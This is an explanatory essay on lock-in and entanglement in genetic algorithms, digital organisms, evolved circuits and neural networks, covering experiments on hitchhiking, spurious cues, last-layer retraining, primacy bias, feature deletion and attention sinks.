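A genetic algorithm begins with a population of random candidate solutions, usually strings of 0s and 1s, and gives each one a fitness score. Selection copies the fitter strings more often. Crossover then cuts two parent strings at the same place and swaps the ends. If the parents are 11110000 and 00001111 and the cut falls in the middle, the offspring are 11111111 and 00000000. Finally, mutation flips a few bits at random. The offspring replace their parents, and the cycle repeats.

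According to the building-block hypothesis, genetic algorithms work because crossover assembles short, useful pieces that arose in different strings. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, designed problems that should suit crossover especially well. They used a population of 128 strings of 64 bits each, applied crossover to 70% of parent pairs, and flipped each bit with probability 0.005, or about one flip for every three strings. Even the fittest string left no more than 1.5 offspring on average.

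### The Royal Road experiments

The simplest Royal Road problem, R1, divides the 64 bits into eight blocks of eight. Let δᵢ(*x*) be 1 if block *i* of string *x* contains only 1s, and 0 otherwise. The fitness is

*R*₁(*x*) = 8 × (δ₁(*x*) + δ₂(*x*) + … + δ₈(*x*))

A string of 64 ones therefore scores 64. A block with seven 1s and one 0 earns nothing.

The function in the 1992 experiments also gave bonuses for combinations: 16 for each of four neighbouring pairs of blocks, 32 for each completed half, and 64 for the whole string. Over 50 runs each, the algorithm took an average of 590 generations to find the best string with the bonuses for pairs and halves, and 427 without them. Mitchell and colleagues had expected these bonuses to help the algorithm build up to the best string.

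They traced the delay to hitchhiking, in which wrong bits spread because they share a string with a successful block. A string that completes two neighbouring blocks has a fitness of 8 + 8 + 16 = 32, while a string with a single block elsewhere has a fitness of 8. The fitter string's copies spread quickly, and each copy includes all its other bits, right or wrong. Even at 1.5 offspring per generation, one string's descendants could fill a population of 128 in about 12 generations.

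Mitchell and colleagues observed this directly by plotting the share of the population that contained each block. In a typical run, once a pair of blocks appeared, its share rose quickly while the share of one or more separate blocks fell, sometimes to zero. The algorithm then had to rediscover the lost blocks. This loss of variety is a form of premature convergence. Without the bonus, a pair of blocks is worth only twice as much as a single block, so it displaces other blocks less. Blocks were also lost for reasons other than hitchhiking, and new ones often disappeared within a generation or two of first appearing.

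Crossover can separate a wrong bit from the block it accompanies, and it shortened the search from an average of 1,022 generations to 590. But it rarely separates a block from the bit beside it, because only one of the 63 places to cut a 64-bit string lies between them. With crossover in 70% of matings, that cut occurs in about 1% of all matings. A bit 40 places away from the block is separated from it in about 44%.

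### A simple hill climber does better

In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest (1994) compared a genetic algorithm on R1 with three methods that change a single string one bit at a time. They ran each method 200 times and counted how many strings it had to evaluate.

| Method | What it does | Average evaluations to reach the best string |
|---|---|---|
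| Genetic algorithm | Selection, crossover and mutation | 61,334 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | Flips a random bit and keeps the change unless fitness falls | 6,179 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climbing | Tries every bit and keeps the best improvement | Never within 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill climbing | Keeps the first improvement that it finds | Never within 256,000 |

Mitchell and Forrest's *Fitness Landscapes* explains that random-mutation hill climbing can cross flat regions because it accepts changes that leave fitness the same. The other two hill climbers accept only improvements, and they restart from a new random string when no single bit flip improves fitness.

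The random-mutation climber needs about 301 evaluations to complete its first block. Each later block takes longer, because more of the flips fall inside completed blocks and are wasted. The expected total is

301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 6,549

which is close to the measured average. Mitchell and colleagues also analysed an idealised genetic algorithm that draws a completely new random string each time and saves every block it finds. It needs about 2⁸ × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or roughly 700 evaluations, because each new string tests all eight blocks at once. Nobody could use this method in practice, since it requires knowing in advance which blocks matter. But it gives a lower bound for a real genetic algorithm, which took almost 90 times as long.

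Mitchell and colleagues attribute the poor result at least partly to hitchhiking, which most delayed the blocks close to one that was already successful. The cause is still debated, and Howard and Sheppard (2004), who re-examined the failure on R1 in *The Royal Road Not Taken*, noted that researchers had offered several explanations. The two methods also mutate at different rates, which is unrelated to hitchhiking. At the rate used in the 1992 experiments, a population of nearly identical strings changes about one bit every three evaluations, whereas random-mutation hill climbing changes one bit every evaluation. The comparison of 590 and 427 generations is better evidence that hitchhiking slows the search, because only the rewards differed.

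### Why a hitchhiking bit is not locked in

On R1, changing a 0 to a 1 can complete a block but can never break one. Correcting a wrong bit therefore never lowers fitness, whatever the rest of the string contains, so a wrong bit does not meet the definition of lock-in.

The population stalls instead because selection rewards only completed blocks. If a block contains four wrong bits, correcting three of them doesn't raise fitness, so selection doesn't favour the partly corrected strings. Strings with the completed block would have supplied the correct bits, but they have disappeared from the population. Reaching the best string doesn't require a drop in fitness, since the random-mutation climber gets there through single changes without ever accepting a loss. Premature convergence on R1 is therefore a loss of alternatives, as when a policy stops sampling the better action, and involves no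 entanglement.

The loss of alternatives can lead to dependence on other problems. Mitchell and colleagues describe a function with two equally good solutions,

*f*(*x*) = (*x* − ½)²

where *x* lies between 0 and 1. A genetic algorithm at first samples both ends of this range but eventually settles on one through chance. Suppose that three bits encode *x* as a binary number divided by 7:

| String | *x* | Fitness |
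|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 001 | 1/7 | 0.128 |
| 010 | 2/7 | 0.046 |
| 011 | 3/7 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 4/7 | 0.005 |
| 101 | 5/7 | 0.046 |
| 110 | 6/7 | 0.128 |
| 111 | 1 | 0.250 |

Three-bit strings that begin with 0 have the same average fitness as those that begin with 1, so the first bit is incidental as long as the others are random. If the population happens to settle on 0 for the first bit, selection then favours 0s in the other two places. Once the population reaches 000, changing the first bit lowers fitness from 0.250 to 0.005. Every other single change also lowers fitness, and reaching the equally good string 111 requires changing all three bits, so a search by single changes is locked in. Crossover doesn't help even if both solutions are still present, because every string that combines parts of 000 and 111 is less fit than either parent.

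Lock-in requires the best choice for one component to depend on the other components. R1 lacks this property because the best value of each bit is 1 regardless of the others.

### A harmful mutation that became necessary

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, found this kind of interaction in digital organisms. These are small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for computing time on a software platform called Avida. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only reproduce. A program that evolved the ability to perform any of nine logic functions received more computing time. The simplest functions multiplied its computing time by 2, and the most complex, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and writes a 1 wherever they agree.

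EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues traced the line of descent in one of these populations from the ancestor to the first program with EQU. The line had 111 steps, each consisting of one or more mutations. Forty-five steps raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. Fifteen of the harmful steps lowered fitness by less than 3% and may have spread by hitchhiking with later improvements.

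The last step before EQU was much more harmful, destroying a simpler function, NAND, and cutting fitness by more than half. Only two copies of the damaged program ever existed, but in one line of descent the next mutation produced EQU.

Lenski and colleagues tested whether EQU needed the harmful mutation or whether the mutation just happened to be in the same program as a very beneficial later one. They reversed the harmful mutation in the first program that performed EQU and left everything else unchanged. The program could no longer perform EQU, so a mutation that was harmful on its own had become necessary one step later.

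They repeated the test in all 23 populations with EQU. In five, the step immediately before EQU had been harmful. Reversing that step eliminated EQU in three of the five. EQU survived in the other two, so it did not depend on the harmful mutation there. Harmful mutations from earlier in a program's history may also have become necessary, but this count covers only the step just before EQU.

EQU also depended on many other parts of the program. In the population they followed in detail, Lenski and colleagues replaced each of the program's 60 instructions in turn with one that did nothing, and EQU failed in 35 cases. Of those 35 instructions, 27 had arisen since the ancestor, and 26 of them were in place before any program performed EQU. But 22 of the 35 also served simpler functions that were rewarded separately, so most of EQU's parts were already useful for something else and were not incidental.

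One evolved program appeared to need only 17 instructions for EQU, although the shortest program the researchers could write by hand needed 19. The evolved program was partly redundant, so removing instructions one at a time missed some that mattered.

Other histories show that EQU did not require any particular earlier function. Each simpler function was missing from at least one of the 23 parent programs. Lenski and colleagues also withheld the rewards for one or two simpler functions at a time, and 124 of 360 populations (34%) still evolved EQU, compared with 46% when all functions earned rewards. That difference could be due to chance. When only EQU earned a reward, none of 50 populations evolved it, so the search did need rewards for some simpler functions.

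The Avida experiments are strong evidence of entanglement but weaker evidence of lock-in. They show that EQU can depend on a particular mutation in one program and evolve by a different route in another population. But the finished program may not be able to reach that alternative, and the alternative may not be equally fit. Establishing lock-in would require a test that removes the mutation from the finished program and then retrains the program.

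### Crossing a valley

Harmful mutations can also help a population leave a local optimum. In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution*, Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) compared ordinary populations of digital organisms with populations in which they blocked harmful mutations. Over the long term, the ordinary populations reached significantly higher fitness. Some harmful mutations had acted as stepping stones across regions of low fitness between better solutions.

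In another version, Covert and colleagues disallowed neutral mutations. Populations partly made up for the loss through pairs of mutations, one harmful and one that offset the harm. Covert writes on the BEACON Center blog that it is extremely rare for a harmful mutation to help and that nobody can predict which ones will. Without these helpful cases, he says, evolution may stall for very long periods.

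These results show that local optima in Avida obstruct a search that rejects every loss of fitness. A population can cross a fitness valley because a few less fit members may survive long enough to acquire a second mutation. In the six-state example, a variant without the quirk would have to survive with a lower reward until the better partner arose. But crossing a valley can create a new dependence, as it did with EQU.

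A mutation's effect can reverse while it is spreading. *From Bad to Good* (Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers, 2006) describes simulations of a population of RNA molecules in which initially harmful mutations accumulated almost as fast as initially beneficial ones, without stopping improvement. More than half of the harmful mutations that took over the population had become beneficial as they spread. Even an accurate measurement of a component's effect, if made only when the component first appears, may therefore mislead us about why it persists.

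### Cells with no wire to the output

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose functions and connections software can change. A string of 1,800 bits configured a square of 100 cells, each of which could combine signals from its neighbours. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone without a clock. Thompson tested every candidate on the chip itself, so evolution could exploit any physical property that affected the output.

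Fitness depended on the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Under the simplest version of this score, small errors in measuring the two tones directly rewarded useless circuits that just copied the input to the output, making these circuits an inescapable local optimum. Thompson removed this trap by adjusting the weights in the score so that such circuits earned zero.

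After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. He then traced the wires back from the output and found that only about half of the circuit had a path to it.

Next, Thompson searched for the largest set of cells that he could hold at a constant output without affecting performance. A program chose a cell, clamped its output to 0 or 1, and kept the clamp if the circuit still worked. Some clamps in one corner each did too little harm for the program to detect, but their combined effect was noticeable. Thompson therefore checked these by watching the output for several minutes at a time.

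Thompson counted only 32 cells in the working circuit. Yet clamping certain cells damaged performance even though no wired path led from them to the output. For some, the effect was small, such as an occasional unwanted pulse or a slight delay. For one, it was severe, although no neighbouring cell used its computed signal as an input. He suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

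Thompson's clamping experiment is clear evidence that a system can depend on parts that look irrelevant on its wiring diagram. It does not show how the dependence arose, because Thompson clamped the cells only in the finished circuit. He also did not let the circuit readapt with the clamps in place.

Thompson also moved the whole population to a different part of the chip, where the physical properties of the cells were slightly different. The circuit that had been best in the old position lost about 7% of its fitness. Another member of the population immediately came within 0.1% of perfect fitness, and after 100 more generations the population again contained a perfect circuit. The population's dependence on the original patch of silicon was therefore easy to undo. The unwired cells could still have been essential in the new position, because Thompson moved the complete design, including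 those cells.

Evolution may also limit how many parts a circuit comes to depend on. Thompson notes that genetic algorithms like his can favour circuits that mutations tend not to damage, which may explain why his circuit depended on so few cells. Offspring in his experiment had 2.7 mutations on average. If a circuit depended on a third of the genetic string, about 40% of its offspring would have no mutation in that third, compared with fewer than 7% if it depended on the whole string. A circuit that depends on more parts is therefore less likely to pass on a working design.

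### Keeping alternatives available

To reduce hitchhiking, Mitchell and colleagues made three changes to the Royal Road experiment at once. They enlarged the population to 2,000, placed 24 idle bits between neighbouring blocks, and greatly reduced the fitness advantage of each new level. A string with a pair of blocks now had a fitness of 1.4, compared with 1.2 for a string with a single block. The idle bits gave crossover 25 places to separate neighbouring blocks instead of one.

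In preliminary runs, hitchhiking fell significantly, and the population kept examples of all eight blocks throughout every run. Because these runs combined all three changes, they do not show how much each contributed.

Mitchell and colleagues then tried a harder problem with 16 blocks, the same weak selection and no idle bits. A genetic algorithm with a population of 500 completed its first block about as quickly as random-mutation hill climbing. It completed a neighbouring pair of blocks and then a group of four much faster, and about twice as many of its runs completed a group of four. Neither method completed a group of eight within a million evaluations. Weaker selection can therefore help a population combine useful parts, although it also slows the spread of real improvements.

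Higher mutation rates help restore lost bits but also damage correct ones. A perfect 64-bit string has a 73% chance of copying without error when each bit has a 0.5% chance of flipping, but only a 4% chance when that rate is 5%. Experiments also suggest that an intermediate rate is best. Cowperthwaite and colleagues found that when they raised the rate within a moderate range, populations accumulated more harmful mutations and average fitness improved more. In Avida, Covert and colleagues found that substantially raising or lowering the mutation rate reduced or eliminated the long-term benefit of harmful mutations. Adding sexual recombination, the biological counterpart of crossover, did not remove that benefit.

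Selection by itself can settle on a mutation rate that is poor for long-term adaptation. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* explains that harmful mutations hurt a population continuously, whereas the benefits of adaptation come later.

A population with low diversity can still improve. Thompson's population had already become genetically similar before its fitness began to rise, and mutation still produced a working circuit. A converged population gets stuck only if the improvements it needs are too many mutations away or lie across a fitness valley.

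Restarting the search replaces every component, including any that others have come to depend on. How much this helps depends on how often a fresh run succeeds. On R1, the two hill climbers that accepted only improvements restarted whenever they got stuck, yet neither found the best string in 200 runs of up to 256,000 evaluations. They could succeed only from a random string in which all eight blocks already had at least seven 1s. The probability of drawing such a string is (9/256)⁸, or about one in 430 billion, and each run allowed at most about 4,000 restarts.

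In Avida, by contrast, 46% of populations evolved EQU, so five independent populations would have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. However, each new run has to evolve everything useful in the old one again, which partial resets of neural networks are meant to avoid.

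## Experiments that remove a feature and retrain a neural network

Some experiments use a partial reset, which erases some of a network's weights and keeps the rest. Others change the data so that a feature the network relied on stops being useful. Both test whether further training can reach a good solution without the old feature. Further training has mostly succeeded, and where it failed, the cause was often something other than dependence on the feature.

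### Fine-tuning after a planted cue

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added a small box to photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. The position of the box depended on the class, so a network could classify a picture from the box alone. The share of training pictures with a box ranged from 60% to 100% across versions. The box is easier to learn than the object, and the networks relied on it heavily. The experiment tests whether a network drops a feature that is no longer useful, although the box was not incidental, because using it lowered the loss from the start.

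Lubana and colleagues also trained networks on the same photographs without boxes. The loss rose along the straight line between a network trained with boxes and one trained without them, even after they reordered one network's neurons to match the other's, but they easily found curved paths along which the loss stayed low. Draxler, Garipov and their colleagues had found such paths earlier, but between networks that differed only by chance rather than in a feature the experimenters had chosen. A network can therefore lose the box feature without passing through high loss, although ordinary training may not find such a path.

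Lubana and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks that relied on boxes for 100 passes through photographs without boxes. At small and medium learning rates, networks whose original training had included some pictures without boxes stayed on their own side of the straight-line barrier and responded to boxes much as before. At a large learning rate, they crossed the barrier and stopped responding to the boxes. The researchers warn, however, that such large steps probably also distort useful features, so that fine-tuning needs about as much data as training from scratch.

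A stricter comparison allowed only 2,500 photographs without boxes. It included connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), a method that Lubana and colleagues designed to move a network away from its old solution. These are the accuracies of networks whose original training set had boxes on 60% of its pictures:

| Test pictures | Fine-tuning all layers | Retraining the last layer | CBFT |
|---|---|---|---|
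| No box | 75.7% | 71.6% | 74.1% |
| Box in the right position | 98.4% | 95.1% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 36.3% | 73.4% |
| Right box, random photograph | 83.4% | 57.1% | 8.75% |

In the last row, an answer counts as correct if it matches the box, so a network that ignored boxes would score about 10%.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network recognised most objects when there was no box, but still relied on the box when there was one. This is not evidence of lock-in, because the new photographs contained no boxes. The network's response to a box therefore had no effect on the loss, and no update acted to reduce it.

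When every picture in the original training set had a matching box, fine-tuning did change the network, even at a small learning rate. The network had learned nothing about the objects, so it had to learn new features to classify the new photographs. A network that already recognised objects could fit the new photographs without changing its response to boxes.

CBFT adds two terms to the usual loss:

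error on pictures without boxes + |1 − *L*(line)| + (1/10) Σ(classes) ‖mean with boxes − mean without boxes‖²

Here *L*(line) is the loss on pictures with boxes when the network's weights are set to a random point on the straight line between the current weights and the original ones. Pushing this loss towards 1 creates a barrier between the two solutions. The last term penalises any difference between the network's average internal representations of each class with and without boxes.

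That last term directly penalises the network for responding to the box, which fine-tuning on clean photographs does not. The comparison therefore does not show that crossing the barrier ended the reliance, although Lubana and colleagues found that both terms mattered. CBFT also worked less well on a harder version with 100 classes, where the box's colour and position together indicated the class. Accuracy was 42.7% without a box, 36.4% with a random one and 65.0% with the right one, so the network still relied on the box to some extent.

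Dropping the box also lowered accuracy from 98.4% to 71.5% on pictures like the ones in the original training set, where the box matched the correct answer. By the standard of its original training, the network performed better when it used the box.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, got a much better result by retraining only the last layer. One of their tasks, Waterbirds, is to tell land birds from water birds in pictures that combine a bird with a separate background. Only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a land bird on a water background or a water bird on a land background. An ordinary network classified 98.1% of pictures correctly on average, but only 74.9% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

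Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers unchanged and replaced the last layer with one fitted on a small set of pictures with equal numbers of each combination. Accuracy in the worst combination rose to 92.9%. It rose from 46.9% to 88.3% in a task about hair colour, where blond men made up only 1% of the data, and from 55.6% to 70.1% in a task about toxic comments.

This worked because the earlier layers had learned to recognise birds as well as backgrounds. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the original network scored 93.7% on its worse class, compared with 95.5% for a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The networks had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and may have learned about birds from it. But smaller networks without this preparation also learned the useful features in most cases tested.

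Fitting a last layer to fixed features is a convex problem, so every local minimum is also a global one, and the last layer cannot be locked in while the features stay fixed. The network relied on backgrounds because they helped it classify its training pictures, and it stopped relying on them when the pictures changed. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, so the background had improved accuracy on that mix of pictures.

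### Why the two results differ

Lubana and colleagues tried last-layer retraining too, and their networks still followed the box. The main difference lies in the retraining data. Suppose that the last layer computes a score

*s* = *a* × object + *w* × cue

where *object* and *cue* are the strengths of two features. The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is the slope with respect to *s*, multiplied by the strength of the cue. If the cue is absent from every example, that slope is zero and *w* gets no correction. In the balanced bird pictures, the background is present and points to the wrong answer in half of the cases, so a large *w* raises the loss.

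This explanation is incomplete, because a newly fitted layer has no old weight on the cue to preserve. If Lubana and colleagues' new layers started from scratch, some of the features those layers used to identify objects must also have responded to the box. That would be mild entanglement, whereas Qiu and colleagues found separate groups of neurons.

Retraining only the last layer also fails if the network hasn't learned the useful features. Kirichenko and colleagues made pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When each digit always appeared with the same vehicle in training, they could not reliably recover the vehicle from the network's internal features. When they replaced the vehicles with other digits or pieces of clothing, they could recover the bottom image even though the top digit still predicted it perfectly. A perfect cue can thus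 prevent repair through the last layer when the useful feature is much harder to learn than the cue. In Lubana and colleagues' networks, by contrast, fine-tuning all layers ended the reliance on a cue more easily when the cue was perfect.

Even when a network already has other useful features, retraining only its last layer may not reduce its reliance on a cue as much as training the whole network without that cue. Networks trained on ImageNet often classify an object by its texture when texture and shape conflict. An ordinary network chose the shape in 21.4% of such pictures, and retraining its last layer on pictures with the texture removed raised this to 34.0%. A network trained on those pictures from the start reached 81.4%, so retraining the last layer closed only about a fifth of the gap. But the network trained without texture classified only 60.3% of ordinary photographs correctly,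 compared with 76.0% for the ordinary network, which suggests that texture is itself useful for classification.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data. They found that it could improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but left the networks susceptible to misleading features.

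### Early experience and resets

In reinforcement learning, early experience may hinder an agent's later learning. Many agents store their experiences in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) reported in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such agents can overfit to their first experiences and then fail to learn from later ones, a tendency they called primacy bias.

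Nikishin and colleagues let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience, updated its network 100,000 times on those steps alone, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million further steps, the network had still not recovered. In a second experiment, a learner that made nine updates per step performed badly. When the researchers gave its stored experience to a new network with random weights, the new network soon came close to the best possible performance, so the old network had been unable to use data that were good enough to learn from.

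Their remedy was to give some or all of the layers new random weights at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. They tried it with three learning algorithms:

| Algorithm and tasks | Layers reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | All | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through a camera | Last 3 of 7 | 569 | 762 |

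Each score is the average of the middle half of the results. The gain for SAC is the least certain because its confidence intervals overlap.

Performance dropped after each reset but recovered quickly, and on several tasks then rose above its earlier level. The benefit was greatest for learners that made many updates per step. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's score. Two common ways to limit overfitting, penalizing large weights and randomly switching off neurons, did not have the same effect.

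In these experiments, a better solution existed, but ordinary training did not reach it, and removing weights made it reachable. This resembles lock-in, but a reset removes useful, idle and harmful components together, so the results do not identify a component that other computation had come to depend on.

### Overfitting or runaway estimates?

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) repeated the overtraining experiment on a simpler task and partly overturned its explanation. They collected 1,000 steps of experience and made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates before resuming normal training. The more updates they made, the longer the learner took to improve. Some runs remained stuck, but others recovered.

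A network that has overfitted should be accurate on the data it has seen. These networks were badly wrong even there. They estimate the value of an action, meaning the total future reward to expect after taking it, and training moves each estimate towards

reward + 0.99 × estimated value of the next action

The learner may never have tried the next action, so it has no data to correct an overestimate of its value. The error enters the target for the previous action and raises that action's estimate too. Hussing and colleagues suspect that the optimiser's momentum, which carries earlier steps into later ones, then makes the estimates grow out of control. When they kept the learner close to actions it had already tried, the estimates grew much less.

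Their remedy was to divide the list of features *x* that feeds the last layer by its own length:

*f*(*x*) = *x* / ‖*x*‖

The features then always have length 1, and only the last layer can set the scale of the estimates. With this change, the learner began to improve immediately after 100,000 updates on its first data. Its estimates were also about a tenth of the total reward, which is about right because a discount of 0.99 counts roughly the next 100 steps of a 1,000-step task.

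Across a standard set of tasks, normalised learners with 8 updates per step did about as well on average as ordinary learners with resets and 32 updates per step. On harder tasks with simulated dogs, learners with resets alone did no better than random behaviour, because a reset cannot help a learner that has never collected useful experience. The normalised learners did well on these tasks even without resets.

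Much of the apparent primacy bias was therefore a numerical failure that a one-line change can prevent. This failure does not explain all of the bias, since resets still improved the normalised learners at 32 updates per step. Hussing and colleagues also used a different task from the one on which Nikishin and colleagues saw no recovery.

Later work supports separating the two problems. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that unstable value estimates are catastrophic, whereas overfitting to early samples usually causes only a gradual decline. It also finds that networks lose most of their ability to learn very early in training and lose less after each successive reset.

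*A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) reports that resets alone do not remove primacy bias and that more frequent resets can make it worse. According to *AltNet* (2025), the exact cause of networks' declining ability to learn is still unknown.

### Early training in language models

Early data can also interfere with later learning when there is no replay buffer. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) examines models of up to about a billion weights trained on one kind of data after another. Training on the early data consistently made the models worse at fitting the later data, but the effect was smaller in larger models. Experiments on simpler networks suggest that weights used heavily for early data may be hard to reuse, but that a large network can work around them. The paper proposes mixing some of the later data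 into early training to reduce the problem.

Raising the effective learning rate can also free a network from the influence of irrelevant early data, according to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025). The rate must then be lowered so that the network can make fine adjustments. Similarly, Lubana and colleagues found that only a large learning rate ended the reliance on boxes in networks that also recognised objects.

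Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, looked for primacy bias in reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, the method that trains language models to reason. Their first experiment used a small network for recognising handwritten digits, pretrained on data in which some digits were much rarer than others. They then trained the network with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for naming the digit correctly.

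During this second stage, the network got a shrinking share of test pictures right at least once in several attempts. This share did not shrink in networks that started the second stage from random weights. Training on mostly rare digits raised the share at first, but the share later fell because the network forgot the common digits. The more uneven the pretraining, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits. It eventually reached perfect accuracy on the rare digits in the training set, so the early features delayed learning but did not prevent it.

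In language models, Nguyen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed internal features very little. A linear approximation often predicted the trained model's outputs well:

output(θ) ≈ output(θ₀) + slope at θ₀ × (θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ stands for the weights before reinforcement learning and θ for those after it. The old features persisted largely because training stayed close to its starting point. That is weaker evidence for lock-in than a failed attempt to replace them would be. Comparison with a randomly initialised network, which was possible for digits, is also impractical for a language model, because such a model would almost never earn a reward.

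### A dependence built on purpose

Engineers can also deliberately entangle a useless feature with useful ones. A watermark is a hidden pattern of responses that lets a model's owner recognise a copy. Someone can steal a model by training a new one on its answers to many inputs, and an ordinary watermark may not carry over to the copy. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020) trains a model to classify its normal data and the watermark jointly, so that a thief who removes the watermark also loses accuracy on the task.

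The watermark contributes nothing to the task, so a network trained without it could perform equally well. But a thief who could train that network would not need to steal one. This comes close to lock-in by design, because the thief has too little data to train the alternative. This case does not show how often ordinary training makes a network depend on an incidental component.

### When removal hides reliance

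Removing a cue can make a network seem less reliant on it than it is. On Waterbirds, the ordinary network scored 93.7% on its worse class when the background was grey, but 73.8% on the worst combination of bird and background when backgrounds were present. The bird features were enough to give the right answer once the background was gone, much as one attention layer can mask the loss of another in the Hydra effect. A researcher who tested only by removal would therefore conclude that the network hardly used the background. The fine-tuned networks of Lubana and colleagues likewise scored 75.7% without a box but 23.6% with a random one. Testing with conflicting cues can reveal such reliance.

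Removing a feature can also create an unfamiliar input that the network still responds to. To test whether their networks recognised cars and trucks, Kirichenko and colleagues blacked out the digit in the top half of each picture. But a 1 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network might treat the black area as a 1. They therefore also tested for car and truck recognition more directly, by fitting a new classifier to the networks' internal features.

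The network had seldom or never seen a box in the wrong place, so unfamiliarity could partly explain why its accuracy was only 23.6% with random boxes. But unfamiliarity could not explain why 83.4% of its answers matched the box when the photograph was random. Measuring which wrong answers a network gives can therefore distinguish reliance on a cue from general disruption.

### Silencing and deleting

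*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) compared silencing a feature with deleting it in a network small enough to trace completely. The network compresses 16 input features into four numbers and is trained to reconstruct the features from them. Because there are fewer numbers than features, the features have to share directions. In the main experiment, two features, A and B, pointed in opposite directions along the same line.

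Samanta and colleagues penalised the network for reporting B while keeping the compression stage fixed. They measured how often the network's output for B was higher on an input with B than on one without, counting ties as half, so that chance is 0.5. Across 30 networks, this measure averaged 0.853 before the penalty and 0.504 after it. Restoring only the output's bias raised it to 0.820. The penalised network still computed a useful signal for B, but the output stage cut it off below a threshold.

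A larger output was not enough to show recovery. When Samanta and colleagues reversed the sign of every negative signal, the network's output for B was strong, but often when only A was present. In another set of 100 networks, the same change lowered the measure to 0.159, well below chance.

Deleting B's direction from the compressed representation lowered the measure to 0.499 and raised the error on A from 0.0203 to 0.0457, whereas silencing B left A's error unchanged. If the cosine between the directions of A and B is ρ, deleting B's direction leaves 1 − ρ² of A's squared length, which is only 19% at ρ = −0.9. Deleting B's direction can therefore make B look necessary to other computations even if none of them uses it, because the deletion also damages A.

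Further training could delete the feature more selectively. When Samanta and colleagues let the compression stage learn as fast as the rest of the network, the strength of B in the representation fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, after which restoring the bias no longer helped.

To find the cause, they took the silenced networks and trained different outputs separately. Training only the other 15 outputs reduced the strength of B to 0.0025. When they did the same but set B to zero in every input, its strength stayed at exactly 0.2. Training only B's own output left it at 0.1756. The other outputs had driven B out because it interfered with them. For an independent feature, under simplifying assumptions, the interference adds

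(σ²/*n*) *v*ᵀ*H**v*

to the loss, where *v* is B's contribution to the representation, σ² is the variance of B, *n* is the number of outputs, and *H* measures how strongly the other outputs respond. The extra loss is zero only if the other outputs do not respond to B at all, so gradient descent shrinks any part of *v* that affects them.

Shared space therefore does not always protect an unneeded component. Lock-in requires other computation to benefit from the component, and here B only added noise. But the deletion was incomplete. A linear probe could barely detect B afterwards, while a more flexible probe still scored 0.718, compared with 0.931 before the penalty. Adding a little noise to the representation reduced the flexible probe's score to 0.506. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave the same way. The features in this experiment were independent of one another,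 which is rare in a language model.

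## Attention sinks as a test case

Attention sinks are a well-studied candidate for lock-in in large language models. Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token of a text, even when that token carries little meaning. Removing that token can ruin the model's predictions, yet researchers have trained models that largely lack this behaviour and predict text about as well or better.

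### Weights that must add up to one

An attention head passes information to each token from the tokens before it. For every token it computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token *j* up to that point. This gives a score *s*ⱼ, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

*a*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*s*ₖ)

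The head outputs the average of the values, weighted by *a*ⱼ. Because the weights always add up to 1, it outputs some mixture of values even when no token is relevant.

Suppose a head covers 100 tokens, none of them relevant, and every score is 0. Each token gets a weight of 0.01, and the output is a plain average of their values, which isn't useful to later layers. If the first token scores 7 instead, it takes 92% of the weight. If its value is also close to zero, the output shrinks to about 8% of the average. The head can still respond to a relevant token, which would take 95% of the weight with a score of 10.

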